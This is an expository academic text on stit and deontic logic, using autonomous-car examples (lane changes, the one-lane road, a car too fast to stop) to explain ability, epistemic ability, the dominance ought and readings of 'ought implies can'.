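Kenny's cards raise a problem that the van does not, because the order of the pack is fixed before anybody draws. If the tenth card from the top is the queen of hearts, and we count "take the tenth card" as an action of its own, that action guarantees a red card. By our definition, Kenny *can* therefore draw a red card, and by the same reasoning he can draw a black one. We get his verdict only if we treat drawing as a single action with an unsettled result. The van's result really is unsettled at the moment of choice, whereas Kenny doesn't know which action to take.

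Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, draw the distinction with almost the same example. Someone with a full pack of cards face down in front of them has the *causal* ability to pick the queen of diamonds but lacks the *epistemic* ability. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes a woman who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. Most people would say she can't open it. In a weaker sense she can, because she can dial any number, including the right one. Schwarz thinks "can" regularly has both readings. In the stronger one, roughly, the agent could do the thing simply by deciding to. Sometimes only the weaker reading makes sense. For example, Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but not by choosing that exact time.

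Suppose the car is on a road that is either wet or icy, and its camera gives the same picture in both cases. On a wet road, braking and then steering is sure to take it into the next lane, while steering without braking may fail. On ice it is the other way round. Either way, the car has an action that guarantees the lane change, so in the causal sense it can change lanes. It may even know that one of the two manoeuvres will work, but it can't tell which one.

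Computer scientists deal with this in alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman presented in 2002. A strategy in ATL is a rule that assigns an action to every state. It is *uniform* if it assigns the same action to any states the agent can't tell apart. The car has four strategies for the two surfaces:

| Strategy | Works if wet? | Works if icy? | Uniform? |
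|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake, then steer | Yes | Not surely | Yes |
| Always steer without braking | Not surely | Yes | Yes |
| Brake first if wet, only steer if icy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only steer if wet, brake first if icy | Not surely | Not surely | No |

The car can't use the one strategy that always works, because it can't tell apart the situations in which that strategy requires different actions. According to *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019), in logics of this tradition an agent knows how to achieve something if a *uniform* strategy achieves it in every state the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. Our car has no such strategy for changing lanes, so it doesn't know how to change lanes. An early attempt to add knowledge to ATL didn't require uniformity, so it counted agents as able to do things they could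 do only by guessing right.

Stit logic has a further difficulty, because its actions are sets of histories through one moment. Different histories run through the wet moment and the icy moment, so no action at one is identical to an action at the other, and "doing the same thing in both" has no meaning yet. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) therefore adds *action types*, which are labels such as "brake, then steer". A type's token at a given moment is the set of histories that performing it there leaves open. An agent has the epistemic ability to bring about C if there is a type available to it that it knows guarantees C. The type must therefore guarantee C at every moment the agent can't rule out, and neither of the car's two types does.

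Without action types, there are two ways to combine the operators already in use, with K for "the car knows that". K∃[car cstit: C] means that the car knows it has some action that works, which is true here, so the formula is too weak. ∃K[car cstit: C] means that the car could *knowingly* see to C. If the car's knowledge covers only its surroundings and not its own choice, this formula is too strong, because it requires every available action to guarantee C. Horty and Pacuit rejected both formulas. Duijf and colleagues keep the stronger one by letting what an agent can distinguish depend on the history as well as the moment, so that its knowledge can include what it is doing. They prove that any model with action types has a counterpart without them in which the formula expresses the same epistemic ability. The disagreement is therefore about how to formalize the ability, not about whether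 the car in the example has it.

Whether a car that failed to change lanes on ice could have done so depends on which sense an investigator uses. It could have in the weaker sense, because steering without braking would have worked, but not in the stronger sense, because it had no way to determine that. Schwarz argues that duties require ability in the stronger sense, so that Maisy has no obligation to open the safe even if opening it would prevent a tragedy.

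### Waiting for the guarantee

Now suppose the van's driver doesn't always make room. The car can push in at once, or wait until the van has moved ahead or dropped back and then decide again.

| Now | What the van does | Later | Does the car change lanes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in | Brakes | – | Yes |
| Push in | Holds its speed | – | No |
| Wait | Moves ahead | Merge behind it | Yes |
| Wait | Moves ahead | Stay | No |
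| Wait | Drops back | Merge ahead of it | Yes |
| Wait | Drops back | Stay | No |

Neither pushing in nor waiting guarantees a lane change. If the car pushes in, the van may hold its speed, and if the car waits, there are still two histories on which it never merges. By the definition used so far, the car therefore can't change lanes. This is an odd reason to deny it the ability, because on those two histories only the car's own later choice stops it from merging, and the definition treats that choice as if it were bad luck.

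A strategy solves this problem. "Wait, then merge wherever the van has left room" allows only two of the six histories, and the car changes lanes on both. In *Using STIT theory to talk about strategies*, Broersen and Herzig (2016) treat single actions as one-step strategies and also consider long-term strategies. In this wider sense, the car can change lanes if some strategy guarantees that it will. The ATL operator ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ expresses this, and Duijf and colleagues note that the stit counterpart is the usual formula for ability with a strategic "sees to it" inside. An agent that can do something in one step can also do it by strategy, but the converse fails, as the table shows. Logics for learning agents also use strategic operators.

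The guarantee holds only if the car sticks to its strategy, and only because the van must move sooner or later. If the van could stay alongside until the road ends, there would be a history on which no gap opened, and the strategy would guarantee nothing.

Taking more time can also let the car learn what it doesn't know. The car that can't tell water from ice might touch the brakes lightly and measure how the wheels respond. It can then tell the two surfaces apart, and a uniform strategy may assign a different manoeuvre to each. So a car that doesn't know how to change lanes in one step may know how to do it in two, provided the test leaves enough room for the lane change.

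### Skill and opportunity

These definitions all concern a particular moment on a particular road, but we often use "can" in a more general sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racket and a ball. She has the *specific* ability to serve. If she is miles from the court without a racket, she keeps only the *general* ability. Likewise, a car that has changed lanes safely ten thousand times can change lanes, in the general sense, while parked in a garage or hemmed in by lorries.

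Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. Some say a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. John Maier has suggested instead that having a general ability means having the specific one across a range of circumstances. His order suits our model better, because the trees already show whether the car can change lanes at a given moment. We could then say that the car has the general ability if "can" is true at enough moments of a certain kind, such as when it is on a dry motorway with a gap of at least 50 metres. But somebody has to choose the kind of moment and decide how many are enough, as testers must when they credit a language model with a capability. A car may have the general ability for one range of circumstances but not for a wider one. Simon Kittle calls an ability more *global* the wider the range of circumstances in which the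 agent can exercise it.

An approval authority needs to know about a car's general abilities, while a crash investigator needs to know about its specific ones. The sentence "The car can brake for pedestrians" may be true in the approval report but false of the car at the place where it hit a pedestrian.

The distinction also weakens Kenny's dart argument. A player who is "unable to repeat the performance" lacks a general ability, and Mandelkern (2024) remarks in *Chance, Ability, and Control* that everyone accepts that one success doesn't prove a general ability. To refute Success in its interesting form, Kenny must deny that the player was able to hit the bull's-eye *with that throw*.

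### Skilled agents guarantee very little

A good golfer can sink an easy putt, though she sometimes misses one. If "can" required an action that guarantees success, she could not sink it, and almost no one could do the difficult things they do. The same requirement implied that the car could not change lanes, because it had a one-in-a-million chance of losing its grip.

One option is to require a good chance of success instead of a guarantee. On a simplified version of Romy Jaster's account, an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to. The golfer and the car then have the ability, and the hopeless dart player doesn't. The account also works for Kenny's cards. If the required rate is 90 per cent, someone drawing blind can draw a card that is red or black, because they always succeed, but can't draw a red one, because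 they succeed only half the time. However, the account requires probabilities, which our trees don't contain, and we would have to choose the threshold.

Mandelkern rejects the threshold as well. He holds that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it, even if they succeeded by luck. His evidence is how people talk about chances. Susie, aged five, throws darts wildly and hits the bull's-eye about once in a thousand throws. Mandelkern says there is a 0.1 per cent chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because Susie has no control over where the dart lands. Similarly, if a pianist has a 20 per cent chance of playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata without a mistake, it seems right to say there is a 20 per cent chance that he *can* do so. These figures fit an analysis on which "she can hit it" means roughly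 "if she tries, she will".

On that view, Kenny's card player either can draw a red card or can draw a black one, and we don't know which. In the firm merge, the view makes "can" depend on the history. The car could change lanes on h5, where it merges smoothly, but not on the history where it loses its grip. Under our definition, "can" depends only on the moment, so an engineer can check it before anything happens.

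Mandelkern's own intuitions and some informal polling are thin evidence for the argument. People asked for the chance that Susie *can* hit the bull's-eye may simply give the chance that she *will*, a worry Mandelkern himself raises and rejects. The choice of words matters too. In *Ability modals as causal modals*, Santorio finds it natural to say that a beginner "can" hit the bull's-eye on this throw because beginners are sometimes lucky, but not that she "is able to". Intuitions about machines are even less steady. The blog post *Ability, control, and chance* imagines a machine that aims its darts in a fixed direction while random gusts determine where they land, and is unsure whether the machine has the ability to hit the bull's-eye.

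None of this settles which notion of "can" an engineer should use. For "the car can avoid the cyclist", the guarantee is the right standard, because it is little comfort that the car would avoid her with luck. But every real car could skid, burst a tyre or lose power, so an engineer can prove a guarantee only by leaving such histories out of the tree. Leaving them out sets a threshold after all, and it would be better to state it.

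### What inability leaves open

Wang gives inability its own operator, defined as the negation of ability in Coalition Logic. The operator adds nothing to what the logic can express. Wang uses it to bring together the laws of inability, several of which are easy to get wrong.

Suppose the van's driver now wants to keep the car out. The two vehicles act at the same instant, so neither can react to the other.

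| | Van speeds up | Van slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Car aims for the space ahead** | Blocked | Changes lanes |
| **Car aims for the space behind** | Changes lanes | Blocked |

The car is unable to ensure that it changes lanes, because for each action it might take, the van has one that prevents the change. Yet the car does change lanes in two of the four cases. Wang stresses that inability concerns what an agent can enforce, not what actually happens.

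The van also cannot ensure that the car stays out. If the van speeds up, the car may have aimed for the space behind, and if the van slows down, the car may have aimed for the space ahead. Wang proves the general point with matching pennies, a game with the same structure as this table. The car is unable to change lanes if, for each of its actions, the van has *some* action that blocks it, but the van is able to stop the car only if a *single* action blocks all of the car's actions. If the van could see which space the car had chosen before acting, it would have a strategy that always blocks the car.

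Neither vehicle alone can ensure the lane change, but both together can, for example if the car aims ahead and the van slows down. By Wang's law, if a group can't ensure something, neither can any smaller group within it, but the converse doesn't hold. Wang also shows that if all the agents together can't ensure an outcome, it can't occur, because in Coalition Logic the agents' choices jointly determine what happens next. Bentzen notes that stit models don't assume this. On our icy road without the firm merge, the car is the only agent and can't ensure a lane change, yet it changes lanes on h2 and h3. To apply Wang's result, an engineer would have to add the ice and the traffic as agents.

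Wang suggests that many safety requirements have the form "the system is unable to ensure harm", but warns that meeting such a requirement doesn't make a system safe. If we replace "changes lanes" in the table with "collides", neither vehicle can ensure a collision, yet half the cases are collisions. A passenger would want the car to be able to ensure *no* collision, which it can't do in that table.

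## The gambler and the two drivers: what an agent ought to do

On the icy road in ordinary traffic, the best of the six histories is h3, in which a gap opens and the car changes lanes. Someone looking only at results could therefore say, "It ought to be that the car changes lanes." But the car has no duty to see to it that it changes lanes, because its only optimal action doesn't guarantee a lane change.

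Logicians call a statement about how things should turn out an *ought-to-be*, and a statement about what an agent should do an *ought-to-do*. *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck* (Meder 2018) retells an example that Horty used to show the difference. Albert has given the best performance at a gymnastics competition, but the judge is biased. "Albert ought to win the medal" is a judgement about the situation. Albert can do nothing more about it, and nobody will blame him if he loses. "Albert ought to practise harder" is about Albert, and it is his fault if he doesn't. The two sentences have the same grammar, so we can't tell from the wording which kind of "ought" somebody means by "the car ought to change lanes".

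With finitely many histories, it ought to be that A (written ○A) exactly when A is true on every history with the highest value. This condition doesn't mention an agent. Van Berkel and Lyon also recognise an intermediate reading, "it ought to be the case for this agent that A", which is weaker than a duty to see to it that A.

### Double or nothing

An older proposal, which Meder calls the Meinong-Chisholm thesis, derives an agent's duties from what ought to be: an agent ought to see to it that A if and only if it ought to be that the agent sees to it that A. In symbols, the car's duty is ○[car cstit: A]. The proposal needs no ranking of actions, and it gives the right result on our icy road. The car changes lanes on h3 without seeing to it, so the car has no duty to see to a lane change.

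Horty's gambling problem shows where the older proposal goes wrong. An agent has 5 dollars and can stake them on a coin toss. If he gambles, he ends up with 10 dollars or nothing, and if he refuses, he keeps his 5 dollars. The best history is the one on which he gambles and wins. On that history he sees to it that he gambles, so the older proposal implies that he ought to gamble. Bartha finds it doubly strange that this follows whatever the odds. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the best history would still include a gamble.

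The dominance ought compares the actions instead. Gambling is at least as good as refusing only if its worst result, 0, is at least as good as the best result of refusing, 5, which it isn't. Refusing is at least as good as gambling only if its worst result, 5, is at least as good as the best result of gambling, 10, which it isn't either. Neither action beats the other, so both are optimal. One guarantees that the agent gambles and the other that he doesn't, so he has no duty to gamble and no duty to refuse. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) remarks that a more adventurous agent will prefer to gamble, but that the logic doesn't deal with such preferences.

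The older proposal also leaves out some duties. Suppose the casino pays 5 dollars to anyone who refuses. The agent then has 10 dollars for certain if he refuses, and either 10 or 0 if he gambles. Refusing beats gambling, so he ought to refuse. But the history on which he gambles and wins also has the highest value, so by the older proposal he has no duty to refuse. So neither kind of duty implies the other.

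### Necessity with an added constant

In the 1950s the logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger each tried to define obligation using the ordinary necessity operator □ and one additional constant. Their definitions show how "ought" differs from "must happen". Anderson's constant, V, means that there is a violation or that a sanction is due, and p is obligatory if □(¬p → V). Kanger's constant, Q, means that everything morality demands is fulfilled, and p is obligatory if □(Q → p). If V is the negation of Q, the two formulas are equivalent.

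Let □ mean "settled". In the example of the icy road with the ambulance, suppose Q is true on h5 and h6, where the car makes way by merging firmly, and false elsewhere. The car changes lanes on both of these histories, so □(Q → C) is true and the lane change is obligatory. But □C is false, because the car stays in its lane on h1 and h4. On h1 the car has the duty and breaks it. To get from □(Q → C) to C we would need Q, and Q is false on h1. An obligatory event must therefore happen *unless there is a violation*, as there is on h1. Conversely, whatever is settled is also obligatory, which was also a weakness of the dominance ought on the icy slope.

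Whether the definition works well depends on what the constant Q means. If Q means "this is one of the best histories", □(Q → p) is just the ought-to-be, and the gambler's problem returns. If Q means "this agent is taking an optimal action", the formula is true exactly when the dominance ought is true. So we can write even Horty's "ought" as necessity plus a constant, but we have to rank the actions before we know where the constant is true.

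A single constant doesn't solve the problem of what to do after a violation either. If □(Q → C) is true, then so is □(Q → (¬C → S)) for any S. "If the car doesn't change lanes, it should speed up" is therefore true, as it was when the plain box stood for duty. Logicians usually add an operator for conditional obligation, which depends only on the best cases in which the condition holds.

### Two drivers on a one-lane road

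Horty's second thought experiment, which Pigozzi and van der Torre quote from his 2001 book, involves two drivers, whom we can call Anna and Ben. They are approaching each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or communicate. Each must choose independently and at the same moment whether to swerve or continue. They can swerve in only one direction, so they avoid a crash only if exactly one of them swerves.

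| | Ben swerves | Ben continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna swerves** | r2: crash, value 0 | r1: no crash, value 1 |
| **Anna continues** | r3: no crash, value 1 | r4: crash, value 0 |

To find out what Anna ought to do, we compare her actions "whatever the others do", which takes four steps:

1. We list what Ben might do. Anna can't influence his choice, so for her it is like the weather. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) accordingly treats the joint choice of all the other agents as a "state (of nature)". Here there are two states. With three other drivers and two options each, there would be eight.
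2. For each state, we find the histories that each of Anna's actions leaves open. In this case there is always exactly one, but ice on the road could add more.
3. We compare the values within each state. If Ben swerves, continuing is better for Anna, by 1 to 0. If Ben continues, swerving is better, again by 1 to 0.
4. We count an action as at least as good as another only if it passes the comparison in every state. Neither of Anna's actions does.

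So neither action beats the other, and both are optimal. Anna has no duty to swerve and no duty to continue, and by symmetry the same is true of Ben.

We compare state by state because otherwise we would miss some duties. Suppose a crash-free outcome is now normally worth 10, and Anna can continue with or without braking. She can't stop in time, but braking softens a crash and makes it easier to get past Ben. If she brakes, the outcome is worth 10 if Ben swerves and 2 if he continues. If she doesn't brake, it is worth 9 and 0. Braking is therefore better than not braking in both states. If we put the two states together, we would compare the worst result of braking, 2, with the best result of not braking, 9, and find neither option better. Swerving is also still optimal, so Anna doesn't have to continue, but *if* she does, she ought to brake.

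Now suppose that in the original case both drivers continue and crash. Afterwards Anna says, "I ought to have swerved." Horty calls this the orthodox ought, an operator that compares her actions only in the state that actually occurred. Since Ben continued, swerving would have been best. This ought depends on the history, so Anna ought to swerve on r1 and r4 and continue on r2 and r3. The dominance ought instead compares her actions across all the states possible at the moment of choice. Horty concludes that Anna may regret her choice but that we can't blame her for it, because either choice could have led to a crash.

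The orthodox ought is of little use as advice. Anna can't know which history she is on when she chooses, and the two drivers' duties conflict. On r4, each driver ought to have swerved, but if both had done so, they would have crashed on r2.

### What the pair ought to do

We can also treat Anna and Ben as a single agent. Meder follows Horty in defining a group's action as a combination of one action from each member, which leaves open only the histories that all these individual actions have in common. Stit logic assumes that at least one such history always exists, so no agent can deprive another of a choice. Bentzen calls this assumption strong but central to the theory.

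The pair has four actions, each with a single history. There are no other agents, so there is only one state to consider. The actions leading to r1 and r3 have the value 1 and are better than the two that lead to a crash. Both optimal actions guarantee that there is no crash, so the pair ought to see to it that they don't crash. Neither driver alone has such a duty or could fulfil it.

When the drivers avoid the crash, neither has seen to it. On r1 Anna swerves, but her action also leaves r2 open, where Ben swerves too and they crash. Ben's action leaves r4 open, where both continue and crash. Only their joint action guarantees that they get past each other. For the same reason, neither driver alone sees to the crash on r4. An investigator therefore can't name one driver who prevented or caused the crash in the sense of "sees to it".

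A group's duties can differ even more sharply from those of its members. Suppose the verge is soft on Ben's side, so that r3, where only he swerves, is worth 6, while r1, where only Anna swerves, is worth 10. The pair now has a single optimal action and ought to see to it that Anna swerves. Anna still has no duty to swerve, because Ben might swerve as well. On r3 each driver makes the best choice given what the other does, yet together they fail to do what they ought. Conversely, Bartha reports that Horty proved that if a group's choice is optimal in the orthodox sense, so is each member's.

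If a sign gave Ben priority and Anna could rely on him to continue, we could ignore the state in which he swerves, and Anna would have a duty to swerve. But this duty depends on Ben obeying the sign. One challenge for deontic logic, according to Pigozzi and van der Torre, is to derive duties for agents who can't assume that others will comply with theirs. The same problem arises with any set of traffic rules.

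### A professor who gambles on himself

An agent's own later choices can create a similar difficulty. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and could easily do it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. Horty gives the value 10 to accepting and writing, 0 to accepting and not writing, 5 to declining, and 4 to declining but writing the review anyway.

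If we look only at the present choice, accepting leads to 10 or 0 and declining to 5 or 4. Neither is better, so the professor has no duty either way. If we compare strategies, which also fix his later choice, "accept, then write" is the best of the four, so he ought to accept. Philosophers call this view possibilism, because it takes into account everything the agent *could* do later. Actualists look at what he *will* do, and since he won't write the review, they hold that he ought to decline.

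Actualists take it as given that the professor won't write. The calculation for the present choice doesn't express their view, because it treats him as gambling on his own later choice.

A car can be in the professor's position. Suppose it could overtake safely if it later braked hard, but its software never brakes hard. A possibilist would say the car ought to overtake if that is part of its best strategy, even though we know it won't brake hard afterwards. The actualist answer is clearly better for deciding whether to let this car overtake. The possibilist answer is still useful to the engineer, who can change the software.

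### Too many ties

Horty's ranking of actions leaves many choices undecided. Meder describes a choice in which one action may lead to the best result and can't lead to the worst. For example, the first action might bring 10 or 5, and the second 6 or 0. Meder sees good reasons to prefer the first. But its worst result, 5, is lower than the second's best result, 6, so Horty ranks neither above the other.

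Other rankings decide more cases. *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, by Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, mentions strong, optimistic and pessimistic ways to turn a ranking of worlds into a ranking of sets of worlds. Horty's is the strong one. The optimistic ranking compares the best results, and the pessimistic ranking compares the worst. The gambler ought to gamble under the optimistic ranking, since 10 is more than 5, and ought to refuse under the pessimistic one, since 5 is more than 0. The optimistic and pessimistic rankings therefore build an attitude to risk into the meaning of "ought". Horty's ranking avoids this by giving a verdict only when it would be the same under every attitude to risk.

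Horty's caution is defensible even in Meder's case, where it seems excessive because the optimist and the pessimist agree. Without the odds, we can't be sure that Meder's preference is right. If the first action brings 5 and the second brings 6, each in 99 cases out of 100, the second is better on average, by 5.94 to 5.05. The drawback of this caution is that when a car has no duty in a difficult situation, the specification allows it to do anything, and difficult situations are where engineers most need guidance.

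Bentzen devotes a chapter to deontic logic with repeated removal of dominated actions, a technique from game theory. We cross out each agent's dominated actions and compare what is left. Suppose our car can go ahead or wait, and a van can give way or block the road. Going ahead is worth 10 if the van gives way and 0 if it blocks, while waiting is worth 8 and 4. Neither of the car's actions dominates the other. But giving way is better for the van whatever the car does, so we cross out "block", and going ahead then wins by 10 to 8. The car therefore ought to go ahead, but only if it can trust the van's driver to choose well. The technique doesn't help Anna and Ben, because neither has a dominated action in the original case.

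### Ten miners and what the agent knows

Horty's ranking also takes no account of what the agent knows. The standard example is the miners' puzzle, which *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2025) credits to Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Ten miners are in shaft A or shaft B, and we don't know which. Water is about to flood the mine, and we have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If we block the right one, all ten survive. If we block the wrong one, all ten die. If we block neither, the water divides between the shafts and nine survive.

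Most people would say that we ought to block neither shaft. The dominance ought doesn't give this result, however we draw the tree. The miners are already in one of the shafts, say A. On a tree that starts from this fact, blocking A saves ten, blocking B saves none and blocking neither saves nine, so we ought to block A, although we have no way of knowing this. If we instead treat the miners' location as another agent's choice, blocking A is best in one state and blocking B in the other. None of the three actions dominates another, so we have no duty to leave both shafts open.

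One reply is to distinguish an objective "ought", which depends on the facts, from a subjective one, which depends on the agent's knowledge. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) does so within stit logic, in response to puzzles by Horty about what an agent ought to do when it doesn't know enough. But knowledge alone isn't sufficient here, because if we require an action to be better in every situation the agent considers possible, the three actions are still tied.

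Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, takes an average instead. His logic gives every possible world a number for how desirable it is, and treats all the worlds the agent considers possible as equally likely. An agent ought to perform an action if no other available action has a higher average. Blocking A saves either ten miners or none, an average of five, and the same is true of blocking B. Blocking neither saves nine, so the agent ought to block neither.

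In Cignarale's other example, duties change with information. Alice, who works at a hospital, must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works if the patient doesn't have an allergy, but never works if the patient does. The second works in 40 per cent of cases. Alice doesn't know whether the patient is allergic, so the average success rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and she ought to give the first drug. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Alice knew this too, the averages would be 0 and 40 per cent, and she ought to give the second drug. In Cignarale's logic, Bethany therefore ought to tell her.

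This solution averages the values, so it depends on the distances between them, whereas Horty's dominance ought depends only on their order. If saving all ten miners were worth 100 instead of 10 and the other values stayed the same, blocking a shaft would average 50, far more than blocking neither. The solution also assumes that the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft. If the probability that they were in shaft A were 95 per cent, blocking A would save 9.5 on average, again more than blocking neither. Cignarale leaves such probabilities to future work, but Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) already base the agent's beliefs on probability measures in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*. Ranking by expected value is also common for learning agents.

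Ties also have different effects in Cignarale's logic and under a dominance ought. Suppose that blocking neither shaft saved only four miners. Blocking A and blocking B would then share the highest average, and Cignarale's logic would imply that the agent ought to block A and also ought to block B, although there are only enough sandbags for one shaft. Cignarale accepts that an agent may have several such duties at once. Under a dominance ought based on the same averages, both actions would be optimal and the agent's duty would be to block one shaft or the other, which is more sensible.

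### Where the values come from

Every duty in these examples depends on numbers that somebody has supplied. Bartha points out a difficulty with the numbers in the gambling problem. They are supposed to be the same for all agents, but the gambler's gain is the bookmaker's loss. If we count both equally, every history has the same total value and the example no longer works. Bartha suggests replacing the coin toss with a decision to ban or allow research that could bring the world cheap energy or nuclear disaster. Everybody would then share the gain or the loss, which restores Horty's point.

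Shared values are harder to defend in the drivers' case. Anna and Ben may each prefer the other to swerve, because the car that swerves gets scratched. Anna then ranks r3 above r1, and Ben ranks r1 above r3. A single column of values can't represent this conflict. Bartha also notes that it seems unable to represent the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does what is best for itself and the result is worse for all. He proposes letting values differ between agents and leaving some histories unranked. The logic would then no longer be purely utilitarian.

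The values can also be wrong. If a developer gives too much weight to a short journey, the car may have a duty to push in. The developer can't use the logic to detect the mistake itself, but can use it to work out which duties follow from the values. If one of those duties is absurd, the values need changing. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare designing and checking obligations to reward shaping, in which engineers adjust a learning system's rewards to get the behaviour they want.

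Values are a doubtful starting point for some duties. Pigozzi and van der Torre argue that norms, rather than preferences, should be central to deontic logic. A driver has a legal duty to stop at a red light even if the junction is empty and driving on would harm nobody. We can reproduce this duty by giving a low value to every history on which the car runs the light. But then we have used the rule to choose the values, so deriving the duty from them is circular.

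## A car that cannot stop in time: does "ought" imply "can"?

In the introduction to their 2021 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that a car may fail to meet an obligation to change lanes "either by choice or because it can't change lanes". Under the logic they adopt, the second kind of failure is impossible, because a car that can't change lanes has no obligation to do so. Their formula for the rule against hitting the car in front also stops holding once a collision is inevitable, and they count this as an advantage because it automatically updates the car's objectives.

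It is less welcome if the car caused its own inability to stop. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the road and a car is driving towards it too fast. At moment m1 the car can still stop in time. If it brakes, it reaches m2, where it has stopped behind the lorry. If it keeps its speed, it reaches m3, where it is too close to stop.

| At m1 | Next moment | What the car does then | History | Does it stop in time? | Value |
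|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | m2 | Wait | s1 | Yes | 10 |
| Brake | m2 | Turn back | s2 | Yes | 8 |
| Keep speed | m3 | Brake hard | s3 | No, it hits the lorry slowly | 3 |
| Keep speed | m3 | Not brake | s4 | No, it hits the lorry at full speed | 0 |

Let S be the statement that the car stops before it reaches the lorry. At m1 braking is the only optimal action, since its worst value is 8 and the best value of keeping speed is 3. Braking guarantees S, so the car ought to see to it that it stops in time. At m3, S is false on both remaining histories, so the car no longer has this duty. A court would not accept a driver's argument that he had no duty to stop because he was going too fast to stop.

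### Three ways to reconcile the sentence with the logic

Perhaps the car had its duty earlier. At m1 it ought to stop and can, and at m3 it can't and has no such duty. The car then fails in a duty that it later can't fulfil, but it failed at m1, by choice. This explanation allows only failure by choice, as does the logic as a whole, because whenever the car has a duty, all its optimal actions fulfil it, so a car that doesn't fulfil it has taken an action that isn't optimal.

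Alternatively, "can't" may refer to a general skill. Our trees include actions that the software never selects. A car with no routine for merging may therefore still have an action that guarantees a lane change, and a duty to take it, even though its developers correctly say that it can't change lanes. This reading explains the sentence about lane changes, but it doesn't explain the case at m3, where the brakes themselves are not good enough.

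Or the duty may come from the law rather than from the model's values. A stop sign still applies to a car whose brakes have failed, and one could say the same about the lorry. This reading fits the sentence best, because the duty and the inability exist at the same time. However, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas exclude general traffic law from their formalization, and the dominance ought couldn't express such a duty anyway, since it picks out the best of the actions still available.

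In the basic models of van Berkel and Lyon, by contrast, the car can have an obligation it cannot meet, because the ideal worlds don't have to lie within the present moment. For the car at m3, an ideal world may be one in which it stops in time, even though it does so in no history through m3. "The car ought to stop" is then true and "the car can stop" is false. Restoring "ought implies can" requires adding one of its many versions as a further condition.

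### Ten readings

Van Berkel and Lyon collected ten readings of "ought implies can" from the philosophical literature. They write ⊗A for "it ought to be the case for the agent that A". As before, ◇ means "possible" and [car]A means that the car sees to it that A. At m3, it is impossible for the car to stop in time and settled that it hits the lorry. The last two columns of the table show whether each reading, taken alone, permits a duty at m3 to stop in time and whether it permits a duty there to hit the lorry.

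| What "can" requires | Name | Formula | Stop in time? | Hit the lorry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Logical possibility | ⊗A → ¬⊗¬A | Permitted | Permitted |
| Possibility | Actual possibility | ⊗A → ◇A | Ruled out | Permitted |
| Ability | Ability | ⊗A → ◇[car]A | Ruled out | Permitted |
| Violability | Violability | ⊗A → ◇¬A | Permitted | Ruled out |
| Violability | Refrainability | ⊗A → ◇[car]¬[car]A | Permitted | Ruled out |
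| Possibility and violability | Opportunity | ⊗A → (◇A ∧ ◇¬A) | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Ability and violability | Ability and opportunity | ⊗A → (◇[car]A ∧ ◇¬A) | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Control | Control | ⊗A → (◇[car]A ∧ ◇[car]¬A) | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A further "ought" | Normative possibility | ⊗A → ⊗◇A | Permitted | Permitted |
| A further "ought" | Normative ability | ⊗A → ⊗◇[car]A | Permitted | Permitted |

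Logical possibility requires only that the car's duties don't contradict each other. Actual possibility requires that the required outcome can still happen, though not that the car can bring it about. Van Berkel and Lyon object that a lunar eclipse can happen too, but nobody has a duty to produce one. On the icy road without the firm merge, a lane change is possible but no action guarantees it, so a duty to change lanes would satisfy actual possibility but not ability.

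Violability looks odd as a reading of "can", because it requires that the agent be able to violate the duty. On its own it even allows the duty to stop at m3, since the car can easily violate that duty. Philosophers want it in order to rule out duties that nobody could fail to fulfil. Of the ten readings, only the five that include violability or control rule out a duty to bring about what is settled anyway.

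Violability and refrainability are equivalent in stit logic, as van Berkel (2023) notes in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*. The reason is the same as for the two versions of dstit's negative condition. Refrainability seems stronger because it requires that the *agent* can act so as not to fulfil the duty, while a gust of wind that shuts a window would satisfy violability even if I could do nothing about the window.

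Someone who accepts one reading is often committed to others. According to van Berkel, the control reading entails all the others except the two normative ones. The "ability and opportunity" reading entails both the ability reading and the opportunity reading. Each of these entails actual possibility, which in turn entails logical possibility. Opportunity also entails violability. Horty's dominance ought satisfies the ability reading. If we add the condition that the outcome must not already be settled, as we did for the icy slope, Horty's ought satisfies the "ability and opportunity" reading. Van Berkel attributes that reading to the philosophers Peter Vranas and, with some caution, Georg Henrik von Wright.

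The two normative readings are independent of all the other readings. They go back to Jaakko Hintikka, who treated "ought implies can" as something that ought to hold, not as a law. Normative ability describes the speeding car naturally. The car ought to stop, and it ought to be *able* to stop, though it isn't. In their joint paper, van Berkel and Lyon found that normative ability entails normative possibility. Van Berkel's thesis corrects this result, which depended on the assumption that duties extend to everything that follows from their content. Without that assumption, neither reading entails the other.

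### From one moment to the next

So far the duty has lapsed because the car could no longer fulfil it. One might expect it to persist otherwise. Let X mean "at the next moment". The expected law is:

⊙[car cstit: XA] → X⊙[car cstit: A]

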